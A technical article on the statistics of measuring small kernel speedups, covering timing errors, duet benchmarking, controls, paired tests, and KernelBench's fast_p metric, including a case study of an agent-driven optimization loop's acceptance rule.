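If a timer misses part of the work, it misses that part in every repetition, so more repetitions don't remove the error. Besides the CPU timer that can stop before the GPU has finished, described in the previous section, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists a related fault that has given AI-written kernels false speedups on KernelBench. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, and a script that places its timestamps on one stream doesn't time a kernel that runs on another. The reported runtime can then be close to zero.

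This fault is easy to notice when the timer misses the whole kernel. It is harder to notice when only the last 2 microseconds of a 100-microsecond computation run on the other stream, because the script then reports 98 microseconds every time, which gives a false but believable speedup of 1.02.

The script can also favor one program even when the timer is accurate, for example by warming up only the candidate, flushing the cache only before the baseline, or comparing today's candidate with a baseline runtime from last month. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of a small baseline error. Their benchmark has 32 tasks in which AI agents speed up scientific programs. Among 625 correct submissions in an earlier set of results, making every baseline runtime one percent longer, with the candidates' runtimes unchanged, turned 50 that had shown no gain into apparent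 improvements.

### Fresh processes and duet benchmarking

Some conditions stay fixed while a program runs. Bulej and colleagues name the memory layout of the process and the decisions of the Java virtual machine, the software that compiles a Java program as it runs. Timing the same operation a thousand times in one process therefore samples these conditions only once. The variance of the overall mean is roughly v₁/R + v₂/(R × I), where v₁ is the variance between processes, v₂ the variance within a process, R the number of processes and I the number of timings in each. If the standard deviation is 2 percent between processes and 1 percent within them, the mean of a thousand timings from one process has a standard error of 2 percent. Spreading the same number of timings over 20 processes reduces it to 0.45 percent.

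Restarting takes a lot of machine time for programs that warm up slowly. Bulej and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of two versions of GraalVM, a Java platform, takes about 30 ten-minute runs of each version per workload. With 60 workloads and five code changes a day, that comes to 3,000 machine hours daily. Restarting also varies only what the system sets when a program starts. Many Linux systems begin the stack at a random address, so repeated restarts sample different stack positions, but the link order stays the same until someone rebuilds the program.

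The 3,000 hours would be cheaper on rented cloud machines, but other customers' jobs disturb measurements there. Duet benchmarking handles this by running both programs at the same time on the same virtual machine, each on its own virtual core. Every pair of timed operations starts together, so an outside disturbance slows both. Dividing one runtime by the other within each pair cancels most of the disturbance. The method then takes the geometric mean of the ratios within each run and across runs, and estimates a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing whole runs at random from the data.

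Bulej and colleagues tested the method by comparing programs with themselves on several cloud platforms. For 20 Java and Scala workloads, the duet intervals were on average 5.03 times narrower than those from running the programs separately in random order. For SPEC CPU 2017, whose programs run more steadily, they were 37.4 times narrower. Since an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, separate runs would need about 25 times as many measurements to match the first improvement.

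Almost all of the improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data so that paired timings came from different moments. Pairing also made almost no difference on a private server with no competing jobs. *Increasing Efficiency and Result Reliability of Continuous Benchmarking for FaaS Applications* (2024) later applied the method to small programs that cloud providers run on demand, and got stable intervals from 100 results, while other approaches needed up to 500.

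Duet benchmarking can introduce a systematic error of its own. When the faster program finishes, the slower one runs alone and speeds up. Suppose two programs take 1 and 2 units of time when run alone, and running them side by side makes both take three times as long. The shorter program finishes after 3 units. The longer one is then half done, completes the rest alone in 1 unit, and finishes after 4. The measured ratio is 4/3, although the true ratio is 2.

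If running two programs together slows both by a factor k, a true ratio r appears as 1 + (r − 1)/k. With a factor of 3, a real gain of two percent would appear as 0.7 percent. Bulej and colleagues consider this an extreme case and found the error negligible on their private servers. They suggest restarting the shorter program until the longer one finishes, which keeps the load even.

The method is also less useful when the programs depend on different resources, such as the processor and the disk, because a disturbance then affects them unequally. It doesn't correct for memory layout, since each program keeps its own layout. The method was tested on CPUs. Two kernels on one GPU would compete for cache and memory bandwidth, so using the method there would need separate validation.

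### Unmodified controls

A developer can test the whole measurement procedure by submitting the baseline as if it were a candidate. The true speedup of this *unmodified control* is exactly 1, so any other result is measurement error. In the example at the start of this section, where the script copies the input only for the baseline, the control would have a measured speedup of 1.02, which would reveal the mistake.

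Liu and colleagues ran such controls on all 32 tasks of Accelerate Bench. The evaluator rebuilds each submitted program and times it alternately with the baseline in the same isolated environment. It evaluated each control once, and the measured speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. The median is evidence against a bias that affects all tasks, since a one percent advantage for every candidate would have raised it to about 1.01. Individual tasks were less reliable, and five of the 32 controls measured more than two percent slower than the baseline.

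A single control can't show whether such an error would recur, but a second experiment in the same study provides a second judgment of some unmodified programs. The researchers looked for build settings that would speed up each program without changes to its code. On 18 tasks, no setting both passed the tests and beat the unmodified program by more than two percent, so the "selected configuration" was the unmodified program itself. The evaluator judged it separately from the control. The unmodified version of DataLife, a tool that analyses how programs read and write data, therefore received both 0.943 and 1.035, which are almost ten percent apart.

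| Task | Judged as control | Judged as selected configuration |
|---|---|---|
| DataLife | 0.943 | 1.035 |
| VPIC | 1.014 | 1.070 |
| Fluidity | 0.978 | 1.020 |
| PRESTO | 0.986 | 1.016 |
| NEMO | 0.991 | 0.975 |
| LAMMPS | 0.998 | 0.998 |

In seven of the 18 pairs, the two judgments differ by more than two percentage points, and in five the second judgment measures an unchanged program as at least two percent faster than itself. The highest ratio, 1.070 for the plasma simulation VPIC, is far outside the range of the original 32 controls. On many tasks the evaluator draws new inputs for each judgment, but new inputs can't fully explain the differences, because the same program is on both sides of the ratio. Whatever caused the DataLife errors lasted through one judgment, despite the alternating order, but changed between the two. Repeating whole judgments would average out such errors, while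 taking more timings within one judgment might not.

Such errors matter little for a program that runs twice as fast. For smaller gains, controls give a sense of how large the errors are. In a check of the evaluator, Liu and colleagues made a harmless change to how a solver program handles its output and measured a speedup of 1.024, while two unmodified copies measured 1.0005 and 1.0040. The gap is smaller when the comparison includes another experiment on the same task, in which nine evaluations of the unmodified program ranged from 0.982 to 1.0165. The changed program exceeded the highest of these by less than one percentage point.

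Even when a control measures 1.00, a candidate's measured speedup may be less accurate. Two builds of the same source code normally have the same memory layout, so the control can't reveal a layout effect that appears once the code changes. If the baseline doesn't use a second stream, the control also can't reveal errors that come from using one. Optimized programs can also be noisier than the originals. In the experiment with the nine evaluations, the typical CV of repeated timings was 3.48 percent for the baseline and 34.06 percent for one heavily optimized program. The error in a control therefore tends to be the least a developer should expect for a candidate.

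### The check against hardware limits

A developer can detect some errors without timing anything else because they are so large that the reported runtime is physically impossible. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab demonstrates this with the multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100 in BF16, a number format that uses two bytes per value.

The standard method needs 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, additions and multiplications. According to its specifications, the GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in this format, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading the two input matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at the peak memory speed of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Because the GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, the larger of these two times is the minimum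 for the whole operation. If a script reports less than 0.138 milliseconds, the timer is wrong, the kernel skipped some work, or the kernel used a method that needs fewer operations.

The limit is the runtime of a kernel that keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time, takes no time to launch and reads each input only once. Real kernels take longer, so timing errors can go unnoticed. If a kernel really takes 0.200 milliseconds, a faulty timer would have to miss 31 percent of that before the result fell below the limit. An error of one percent would give 0.198 milliseconds, which is plausible. The check also catches only runtimes that are impossibly short. If the script makes an equally fast baseline look slower, at 0.204 milliseconds, both runtimes are physically possible and the reported speedup is a false 1.02.

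## Testing whether a one-percent difference exceeds the noise

Timings still vary after a developer has removed or randomized the systematic errors, so a candidate can finish one percent ahead of an equally fast baseline by luck. A statistical test compares the lead with this variation. The result depends on how the developer pairs the runs, how many pairs there are and, above all, which repetitions count as separate measurements.

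### The paired test

In a paired comparison, the developer runs the baseline and the candidate close together in time, alternates which one goes first, and calculates one number per pair:

d = ln(baseline runtime / candidate runtime)

A positive d means that the candidate was faster. For small gains, the logarithm almost equals the gain; for example, ln 1.01 is 0.00995. Equal speedups and slowdowns also cancel when averaged as logarithms. If a candidate takes half as long as the baseline in one pair and twice as long in the next, the speedups of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25 even though neither program is better, whereas their logarithms average zero.

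From n pairs, the developer calculates the mean of the d values, their standard deviation s, and the standard error s/√n. The t statistic is the mean divided by the standard error. To test whether the candidate is faster, the developer uses a one-sided test, because only a positive result counts, and compares t with the value it would exceed only 5 percent of the time if the programs were equally fast. That value is 2.13 for five pairs, 1.81 for eleven, and close to 1.64 for a very large number.

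The following timings are invented. They come from a machine whose speed changes during the session.

| Pair | Baseline, in microseconds | Candidate, in microseconds | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 0.0090 |
| 2 | 103.0 | 101.8 | 0.0117 |
| 3 | 106.0 | 105.2 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | 102.0 | 100.7 | 0.0128 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 0.0081 |

The mean of d is 0.0099 and the standard error is 0.0010, so t is 9.6, far above 2.13. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the mean. Converted back from logarithms, the interval for the speedup is 1.007 to 1.013. If the developer ignores the pairs and compares the two averages, the difference is 1.0 microsecond with an interval from −3.0 to 5.0, which includes zero, so the developer can't distinguish the gain from noise.

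Pairing works here because the two timings in each pair rise and fall together. If both programs have a CV of σ, and the correlation between the two timings in a pair is r, the variance of d is about 2σ²(1 − r). In the table r is 0.996, so almost all of the variation cancels. Pairing doesn't reduce the variance when r is zero. For example, the ten invented timings per program from the first section have a correlation of −0.03 when paired in the order listed, and the paired test gives a t of 1.6, the same as the unpaired test.

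Developers who have no natural pairs can calculate an interval for the ratio of the two mean runtimes. *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time* (Kalibera and Jones, 2013) recommends a formula that Fieller published in 1954. For the ten timings per program, it gives a speedup between 0.992 and 1.048, the same range to three decimals as the paired logarithms give. Averaging logarithms estimates the typical proportional gain, while the ratio of means estimates the gain in total runtime. The two results differ when one program has many more slow runs than the other.

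### How many pairs a small gain requires

Before measuring, a developer can estimate how many pairs are needed to detect a gain of a given size. Suppose the true gain is δ and the timings within each pair are independent, so r is zero. The standard deviation of d is then √2 × σ, and the standard error of the mean is √2 × σ/√n.

With many pairs, the candidate passes the one-sided 5 percent test if its measured gain is at least 1.64 standard errors. The measured gain varies around δ. For it to clear that bar 80 percent of the time, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the bar, because a normally distributed value falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20 percent of the time. The true gain must therefore be about 2.49 standard errors:

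δ = 2.49 × √2 × σ/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.49² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 12.4 × (σ/δ)²

The 80 percent is the *power* of the test, the probability that it detects a gain that is really there.

For a gain of one percent and a CV of 0.7 percent, the formula gives 6.1, so the developer needs seven pairs. Eight is safer, because with so few pairs the threshold for t is higher than 1.64. At a CV of 3 percent, detecting the same gain takes about 111 pairs. A typical benchmarking run in the study by Feng and colleagues took 2.6 seconds, so 111 pairs would take about ten minutes of machine time. That is practical for one candidate but not for every candidate in a long search.

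The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the gain. At a CV of 3 percent, detecting a two-percent gain takes about 28 pairs, and detecting a half-percent gain takes about 445. Reducing the noise can therefore be more effective than measuring longer. If the timings within pairs have a correlation of r, the developer multiplies the number of pairs by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the 111 pairs needed for a one-percent gain to about 11.

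### Which repetitions count as independent

A benchmarking script can repeat a measurement at several levels, by running a kernel again in the same process, starting a new process, rebuilding the program, or moving to another machine. The n in the formulas above counts only independent repetitions.

Suppose a developer compares two identical programs on a machine where the standard deviation of timings is 2 percent between processes and 1 percent within them, the values used earlier to show the advantage of restarting. The developer starts one process per program, takes 100 timings in each, and treats all 100 as independent. The calculated standard error of the difference is 0.14 percent, but the true standard deviation is 2.8 percent because each process tends to run faster or slower across all its timings. The one-sided test then declares the candidate faster about 47 percent of the time,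 although its false-positive rate should be 5 percent.

*Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) describes this problem for Java programs, which the Java virtual machine may compile differently each time it starts. The paper recommends averaging the timings within each process and calculating the confidence interval from those averages alone, so ten processes with 30 timings each count as ten measurements.

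Kalibera and Jones extended the method to any number of levels. They tell developers to find the highest level at which the results vary randomly, repeat the experiment there, and calculate the interval from the averages at that level. If performance varies from build to build, for example, the averages for whole builds are the independent measurements. Repeating measurements at lower levels is not necessary for a valid result, but it can save time.

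How much time it saves depends on how much each level varies and what each repetition costs. Let v₁ be the variance between processes and v₂ the variance within one. Starting a process and warming it up costs c₁ seconds, and one more timing costs c₂. The most efficient number of timings per process is

√((c₁/c₂) × (v₂/v₁))

rounded up. Kalibera and Jones applied this to four Java programs from the DaCapo benchmark suites:

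| Program | Standard deviation within processes | Standard deviation between processes | Cost of one timing | Cost of a new process | Best number of timings per process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bloat | 14.0% | 2.7% | 35.5 s | 110.0 s | 10 |
| lusearch | 3.4% | 30.3% | 1.7 s | 12.3 s | 1 |
| xalan, 2006 version | 7.2% | 8.9% | 10.8 s | 24.6 s | 2 |
| xalan, 2009 version | 3.5% | 0.8% | 6.7 s | 71.8 s | 15 |

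For lusearch, a developer who looked at a single process would estimate the noise at about 3 percent when it is about 30 percent. Even a thousand processes would not give an average accurate to within one percent. For bloat, 99 processes with ten timings each would be enough. But if the averages for two similar programs are each accurate to within one percent, the speedup between them is accurate only to within about √2 times that, or 1.4 percent, which is too coarse to establish a one-percent gain.

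Timings within a process can also depend on one another. To check, Kalibera and Jones plotted each timing against the one before it and compared the plot with one of the same data in shuffled order. If the timings are independent, the two plots look alike. Some programs drifted steadily, and others alternated between fast and slow runs. For the many programs that never settled within 300 repetitions, the researchers take one timing per process, always at the same position in the sequence, because taking the tenth run from one process and the eleventh from another could shift the result by tens of percent.

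Whether to rebuild the program depends on the workload. Kalibera and Jones repeated Mytkowicz and colleagues' link-order experiment and confirmed that most programs varied more when the order changed, but only with the small "training" inputs that the earlier study had used. They then randomized the memory layout and ran the full-size inputs, using 30 builds of each program. The CV was 1.7 percent for the most sensitive program and below one percent for ten of the twelve. A developer confirming a one-percent gain would still need several builds of the more sensitive programs. Randomizing the layout also made two programs consistently slower, by 3.3 and 6.8 percent.

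Machines and inputs are further levels. Bakshy and Frachtenberg (2015), in *Design and Analysis of Benchmarking Experiments for Distributed Internet Services*, studied tests of new code at Facebook, where each measurement is the computing time for one user's request. Some users have far more data than others, so repeating one user's request says little about the average user. If the script repeats each request T times, and a share ρ of the total variance lies between requests, the variance of the average is larger than for the same number of independent requests by a factor of

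1 + (T − 1)ρ

For most of the site's busiest functions, ρ was between 0.8 and 0.97. When ρ is 0.9, 30 repetitions of one request carry about as much information as 1.1 independent requests.

The Facebook system tests both versions on the same servers, restarting the servers and swapping the versions after the first round. A server that is always five percent slower therefore slows both versions equally. But restarting can change a server's speed for the whole next round, and the researchers found that these restart effects were similar in size to the lasting differences between servers. One swap cancels the lasting differences but samples the restart effects only twice.

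### Skewed timings, bootstrapping and rank tests

The t-test assumes that the average of the measurements is roughly normally distributed. Individual timings can be skewed without violating this assumption, because averages of many independent values tend toward a normal distribution. Georges and colleagues found no significant departure from normality in more than 90 percent of their Java experiments, although some had skewed distributions or two clusters. The assumption is less likely to hold with only a handful of pairs and an occasional very slow run, so a developer might then choose a method that does not rely on it.

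Bulej and colleagues used bootstrapping for duet benchmarking. From n measured pairs, a program draws n pairs at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their average speedup. It does this several thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the averages as the confidence interval. The program must redraw whole independent units, such as processes, together with all their timings. Redrawing single timings from one process would make the interval too narrow because those timings aren't independent.

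Bootstrapping works poorly with very few measurements. Five pairs can be resampled into only 126 different combinations, and if none of the five contains a slow run, no combination will either. The usual bootstrap interval is also too narrow for small samples because it lacks the t-distribution's allowance for uncertainty in the estimated scatter. Bootstrapping is useful for skewed data when there are several dozen independent measurements.

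Rank tests use the order of the values and largely ignore their size. For the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the developer sorts the d values by absolute value, ranks them from the smallest up, and adds the ranks of the positive and negative values separately. A single run of 110 microseconds then counts only as the largest value, as it would at 500. For the ten invented pairs from the first section, leaving out the two ties, the positive ranks add up to 28.5 and the negative ones to 7.5, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. The t-test gives 0.07, so the slow run hardly affects the conclusion.

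A rank test also has a minimum sample size. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the result cannot be significant at the 5 percent level even if the candidate wins every pair. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031.

The main drawback of a rank test is that a candidate can pass it and still take longer overall. Suppose a candidate is two percent faster than the baseline in 95 percent of runs but takes twice as long in the other 5 percent. It would win most pairs and, with enough of them, pass the test. Its mean runtime is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 2, or 1.031 times that of the baseline, so a server that ran it all day would do about three percent less work. If total runtime matters, the developer should test the mean and keep measuring until there are enough slow runs to estimate how often they occur.

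### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A test can miss a real gain because it has too few measurements. With ten pairs and a CV of 3 percent, a candidate that is truly one percent faster passes the one-sided test only about one time in six. A developer who reads "not significant" as "no difference" would therefore discard this real gain about five times out of six.

The confidence interval distinguishes a small effect from a poor measurement. An interval from 0.999 to 1.001 shows that the two programs run at practically the same speed, while an interval from 0.97 to 1.05 shows that the experiment was too noisy to tell whether they do. Both intervals include 1, so a script that prints only "significant" or "not significant" would print "not significant" for both.

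To show that two programs are equal for practical purposes, the developer first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, for example half a percent. The standard procedure then tests separately whether the candidate is less than half a percent slower and less than half a percent faster. The candidate passes both tests at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within the half-percent limits. If the programs are truly equal and the CV is 0.7 percent, about 34 pairs give an 80 percent chance of passing both tests, whereas detecting a one-percent gain at the same noise level takes seven or eight pairs.

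Two systems can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. If two 95 percent intervals of equal width just touch, the averages are 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart, and the p-value is about 0.006. Checking for overlap is still a common shortcut. Georges and colleagues describe it as the simplest way to compare two systems, with overlap meaning that the difference may be due to chance. Because the check can miss significant differences, Kalibera and Jones call it conservative and prefer a single interval for the speedup.

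Few researchers report a confidence interval for a speedup. Kalibera and Jones surveyed 122 papers from computer-systems conferences and journals, mostly from 2011. Of the 90 that measured execution time, 71 gave no measure of variation, and of the 65 that reported a speedup, only three attempted a confidence interval for it.

### An acceptance rule for the RNGD chip

Automated optimization systems must make these decisions many times without a person checking each one. Chun (2026) describes one such system in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*. For a competition in September 2026, a group of language-model agents spent 12 days optimizing three kernels from the language model Gemma-4-12B (qkv, attn_out and ffn) for the RNGD, an AI chip from FuriosaAI. A submission's score was the geometric mean of its three speedups over the official baseline, and the final score was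 9.293.

The agents kept the best version of each kernel, called the head, and tried to improve it. Early in the run, the system accepted a change only if it gained at least three percent. It first used the gain predicted by the compiler's schedule, and later the gain measured on the chip. Most single changes gained less, typically between 1.5 and 3 percent on ffn. To detect these smaller gains, the system adopted a paired test late in the run.

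For each pair, the system submitted one job with the candidate and one with the head, a second apart and in alternating order. Each job measured all three kernels the way the competition's grader did, which took the median of three runs for each kernel. The system calculated

g = ln(candidate score / head score)

for each pair, and then z, the mean of g divided by its standard error. The candidate passed if z was at least 1.64 after 11 pairs. To save time on the shared chip, a test could stop after five pairs if z was above 4 or below −2. Before submitting a version to the grader, the system also required an estimated gain of at least 0.5 percent.

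The chip was fairly steady within a test, where the typical CV of the head's readings was 0.70 percent for qkv, 0.64 percent for attn_out and 0.24 percent for ffn. If these errors are independent, the score has a CV of √(0.70² + 0.64² + 0.24²)/3, or about 0.33 percent. The standard deviation of g is then 0.46 percent, and the standard error after 11 pairs is 0.14 percent. Because the score averages three kernels, the 0.5 percent minimum corresponds to a gain of about 1.5 percent on a single kernel.

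An accepted change to ffn fits these estimates. It reduced the grader's measurement from 241,250 to 234,468 cycles, which sped up that kernel by a factor of 1.029 and improved the score by about 0.95 percent. Dividing that gain by the standard error of 0.14 percent gives an expected z of about 7, and the z from the test was 8.07.

#### The false-pass rate

A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-pass rate of 5 percent only if the system knows the true standard error. With 5 to 11 pairs, it has to estimate the standard error from those same few values, and the estimate is sometimes much too low. In about nine percent of samples of five, the sample standard deviation is less than half the true value. The system then divides by too small a number, which makes an ordinary fluctuation look like a clear gain.

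Under Student's t-distribution, a candidate with no real gain has a 6.6 percent chance of reaching a z of at least 1.64 with 11 pairs, and an 8.8 percent chance with five. These values match the 7 to 9 percent that Chun reports. Raising the threshold to 1.81 for 11 pairs, or to 2.13 for five, would have returned the false-positive rate to 5 percent.

Early stopping adds to these false passes because it gives a candidate more than one chance to pass. If a researcher runs an ordinary two-sided 5 percent test after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the overall false-positive rate is about 14 percent. The RNGD rule limits this increase by requiring a z above 4 for an early pass. With five pairs, a candidate with no real gain exceeds 4 about 0.8 percent of the time, so one early check adds at most 0.8 percentage points to the false-positive rate. If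 z followed a normal distribution, it would exceed 4 only about once in 30,000 tests. Checking again after the sixth and later pairs would add further chances of a false pass, as would testing many candidates in a row.

The minimum gain requirement removes most of these errors before submission. By the noise estimate above, a candidate with no real gain would need a measured gain 3.6 standard errors above zero to reach 0.5 percent after 11 pairs, which happens about twice in 10,000 tests. However, the requirement also prevents the system from submitting a real gain of 0.3 percent on its own, even if the test detects it.

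#### Why pairing cancelled no noise

Chun modelled the pairs on duet benchmarking, in which two programs run at the same time so that a disturbance slows both. On the RNGD, the correlation between the candidate's and the head's deviations was −0.001 over 1,354 pairs. With that many pairs, the standard error is about 0.03, so any true correlation was probably below 0.06. A correlation that small can't have reduced the variance of g by more than a few percent.

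One reason is that the jobs in a pair often did not run at the same time. They were submitted a second apart but went through a queue, so they did not necessarily start a second apart. Only 35 percent of the pairs with known timing overlapped. The scheduler also did not report which device ran each job, so the two jobs may have run on different chips.

There may also have been little shared noise to cancel. Chun checked whether the time of day, the wait in the queue, other teams' jobs or the system's own second job affected the readings. None shifted a reading by more than 70 cycles, which is less than 0.2 percent even for the shortest kernel. The suspected main source of noise was the delay between the software starting work on one half of the chip and starting it on the other. This delay varies from run to run, even between jobs that run seconds apart, so it doesn't cancel.

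Changing what the timer covered reduced the noise more than pairing did. The competition's first grader timed from the start of one half to the end of the other, so the result included the full delay. Under that grader, the fastest and slowest runs of the same attn_out program typically differed by 8.5 percent. The later grader timed each half separately, and the CV for attn_out dropped to 0.64 percent. A range and a CV are not directly comparable, but the later grader excluded most of the delay, which had added a median of 12,500 cycles to a kernel that eventually took about 36,000.

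The alternating order still protected the comparison against slow drift. With no correlation, however, analysing the readings as pairs makes the test slightly less sensitive. Eleven pairs give ten degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, while two separate groups of eleven would give twenty and lower the correct threshold from 1.81 to 1.72.

#### The missing "slower" verdict

In practice, a candidate either passed the test or was labeled "flat". A flat verdict could mean that the change had no effect, that the measurement was too noisy, or that the candidate was slower. Of 174 tests, 110 ended with a flat verdict. In 19 of these, z was −1.64 or lower, while Chun estimates that chance alone would produce about 9 to 14 such results.

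So several flat candidates were probably slower, but most of the 19 can't be identified individually. Four can be identified because their z was below −8. Even with five pairs, a candidate as fast as the head would get a z that low less than once in a thousand tests.

The verdict did not affect which kernels the system submitted, since the system rejected slower candidates either way. But it left the agents that planned the next changes with less information. If a change has no measurable effect, an agent might reasonably combine it with another or try a variation. If it makes the kernel clearly slower, the agent has evidence against that approach and might try the opposite. A confidence interval for g would have separated these cases with no extra runs on the chip. The interval would have been entirely below zero for a slower candidate, narrow and close to zero for a change with little effect,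 and wide for a test that needed more pairs.

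## Speedup thresholds and the fast_p metric

The RNGD system compared each candidate with the current best version in up to 11 pairs of jobs. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks usually times each candidate in only one session, then counts how many beat the baseline by more than a fixed margin, the speedup threshold. When many candidates run at about the baseline's speed, that count depends heavily on the threshold and on how many tries each task allows.

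### How KernelBench counts fast kernels

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a count of this kind that several later benchmarks adapted. The benchmark has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse so that intermediate results never go to main memory. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet. In each task, a language model receives a working PyTorch program and writes a replacement. The evaluator compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs and times each program repeatedly.

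The score is the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and its speedup exceeds p:

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1(candidate i is correct and its speedup is greater than p)

Here N is the number of tasks, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. So fast_0 is the share of candidates that are correct, fast_1 the share that are correct and faster than the baseline, and fast_2 the share that are correct and more than twice as fast. Ouyang and colleagues mostly report fast_1 and suggest raising p as models improve. They consider values of p below 1 useful for training models, because reaching even part of the speed of PyTorch's expert-written kernels is progress.

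The table gives fast_1 for four models of that time, with one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S. PyTorch's default "eager" mode runs each operation separately, while torch.compile first translates the program into combined kernels.

| Model | Eager, Level 1 | Eager, Level 2 | Eager, Level 3 | Compiled, Level 1 | Compiled, Level 2 | Compiled, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
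| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 2% |

On Level 1, DeepSeek R1's fast_1 score is 12 percent against the uncompiled baseline and 38 percent against the compiled one. The compiled baseline is sometimes slower because torch.compile adds a fixed overhead to every run, which matters most for short kernels. A fast_1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

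### How often a kernel with no gain passes

Suppose a correct candidate has a true speedup of s. Its measured log speedup is ln s plus a random error, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ. The candidate counts if the error is larger than ln p − ln s, which happens with probability

Φ((ln s − ln p)/τ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

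If the true speedup equals the threshold, the probability of passing is Φ(0), or one half. At p = 1, a candidate exactly as fast as the baseline passes half the time. More precise timing doesn't change this, because the error is positive half the time whatever the value of τ. If the model gets k independent tries and one pass is enough, the probability rises to 1 − 2^(−k), which is 97 percent for five tries and 99.9 percent for ten.

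When the threshold is above 1, a candidate with no gain passes only if noise raises its measured speedup above the threshold. At p = 1.02 and τ = 1 percent, this requires an error of 1.98 standard deviations. The next table gives the chance of passing for several true speedups, all with τ = 1 percent.

| True speedup | p = 1, one try | p = 1.02, one try | p = 1.02, ten tries | p = 1.02, a hundred tries |
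|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 16% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 2.4% | 21% | 91% |
| 1.01 | 84% | 16% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1.02 | 98% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.03 | 99.8% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one try, the two-percent margin cuts an unimproved kernel's chance of passing from 50 percent to 2.4 percent, but it also rejects half of the kernels with a real two-percent gain and 84 percent of those with a real one-percent gain. With a hundred tries, the margin gives almost no protection against false passes.

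Models are often given many attempts at a task. Ouyang and colleagues also report fast_p@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct and fast enough. On Level 2, DeepSeek V3 rose from 4 percent with one attempt to 37 percent with a hundred. They attribute the rise to attempts with fewer errors and better optimizations. That probably explains most of it, since only a correct kernel can benefit from timing noise. On 34 convolution tasks in Level 1, for example, the model never wrote a correct kernel in a hundred attempts. But at p = 1 and τ = 1 percent, even a kernel two percent slower than the baseline has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

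Tries are not fully independent if the script times the baseline once and reuses that reading for every candidate. If k candidates are all as fast as the baseline, each of the k + 1 readings is equally likely to be the fastest. At p = 1, the chance that at least one candidate beats the baseline is therefore k/(k + 1), or 91 percent for ten tries, compared with 99.9 percent if the tries were independent. At p = 1.02, the chance that at least one passes is about 14 percent for ten tries and 39 percent for a hundred, if the two programs contribute equally to τ.

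Whether 1 percent is realistic for τ depends mainly on how long the kernel runs. If the differences between the repeat runs by Feng and colleagues are normally distributed around zero, τ on an NVIDIA H20 is about 0.5 percent for kernels longer than 1 millisecond and 7 percent for kernels shorter than 0.1 milliseconds. At p = 1.02, a long kernel with no gain would pass about once in 7,000 tries, and a short one 39 percent of the time. Real timings have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so long kernels with no gain would pass more often than this estimate. Still, the longer tasks that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab introduced make a 2 percent threshold far more useful.

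Noise also causes some kernels slightly above the threshold to fail. If the true speedups are spread evenly around the threshold, these missed gains roughly balance the false passes, and with one try per task the total score is about right. They don't balance when many candidates have the same true speedup. This can easily happen at a speedup of 1, because a model that finds nothing to improve can call the same library function as PyTorch. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates do that and the other 80 are much slower. No candidate is faster than the baseline, but the expected fast_1 is 10 percent, and five independent tries per task would raise it to 19 percent.

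### The sampling error of a share

Even with perfect timing, fast_p is only a share of a limited number of tasks. If the tasks are a sample of the kernels that people want to speed up, a score of q on N tasks has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/N)

A score of 10 percent on 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Level 3 has 50 tasks, so each task is worth 2 points, and a score of 12 percent has a standard error of 4.6 points.

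In the first table, o1 scored 12 percent on Level 3 and R1 scored 2 percent, which means six tasks and one. Both models attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeded help to separate them. If o1 also succeeded on R1's one task, it leads by five tasks to none, and otherwise by six to one. A sign test, which calculates how often fair coin flips would come out at least this lopsided, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 for five to none and 0.13 for six to one, so the sixfold difference in score is not significant in either case.

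Larger differences on more tasks are much less likely to be noise. When Ouyang and colleagues let models revise their kernels using error messages and timing data, fast_1 rose from 12 to 43 percent on Level 1, which is about five standard errors. On Level 3 it rose from 12 to 18 percent, a difference of three tasks. The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of tasks. It omits the variation that arises when a model writes different code each time, and the variation from timing noise near the threshold.

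### METR's two-percent margin

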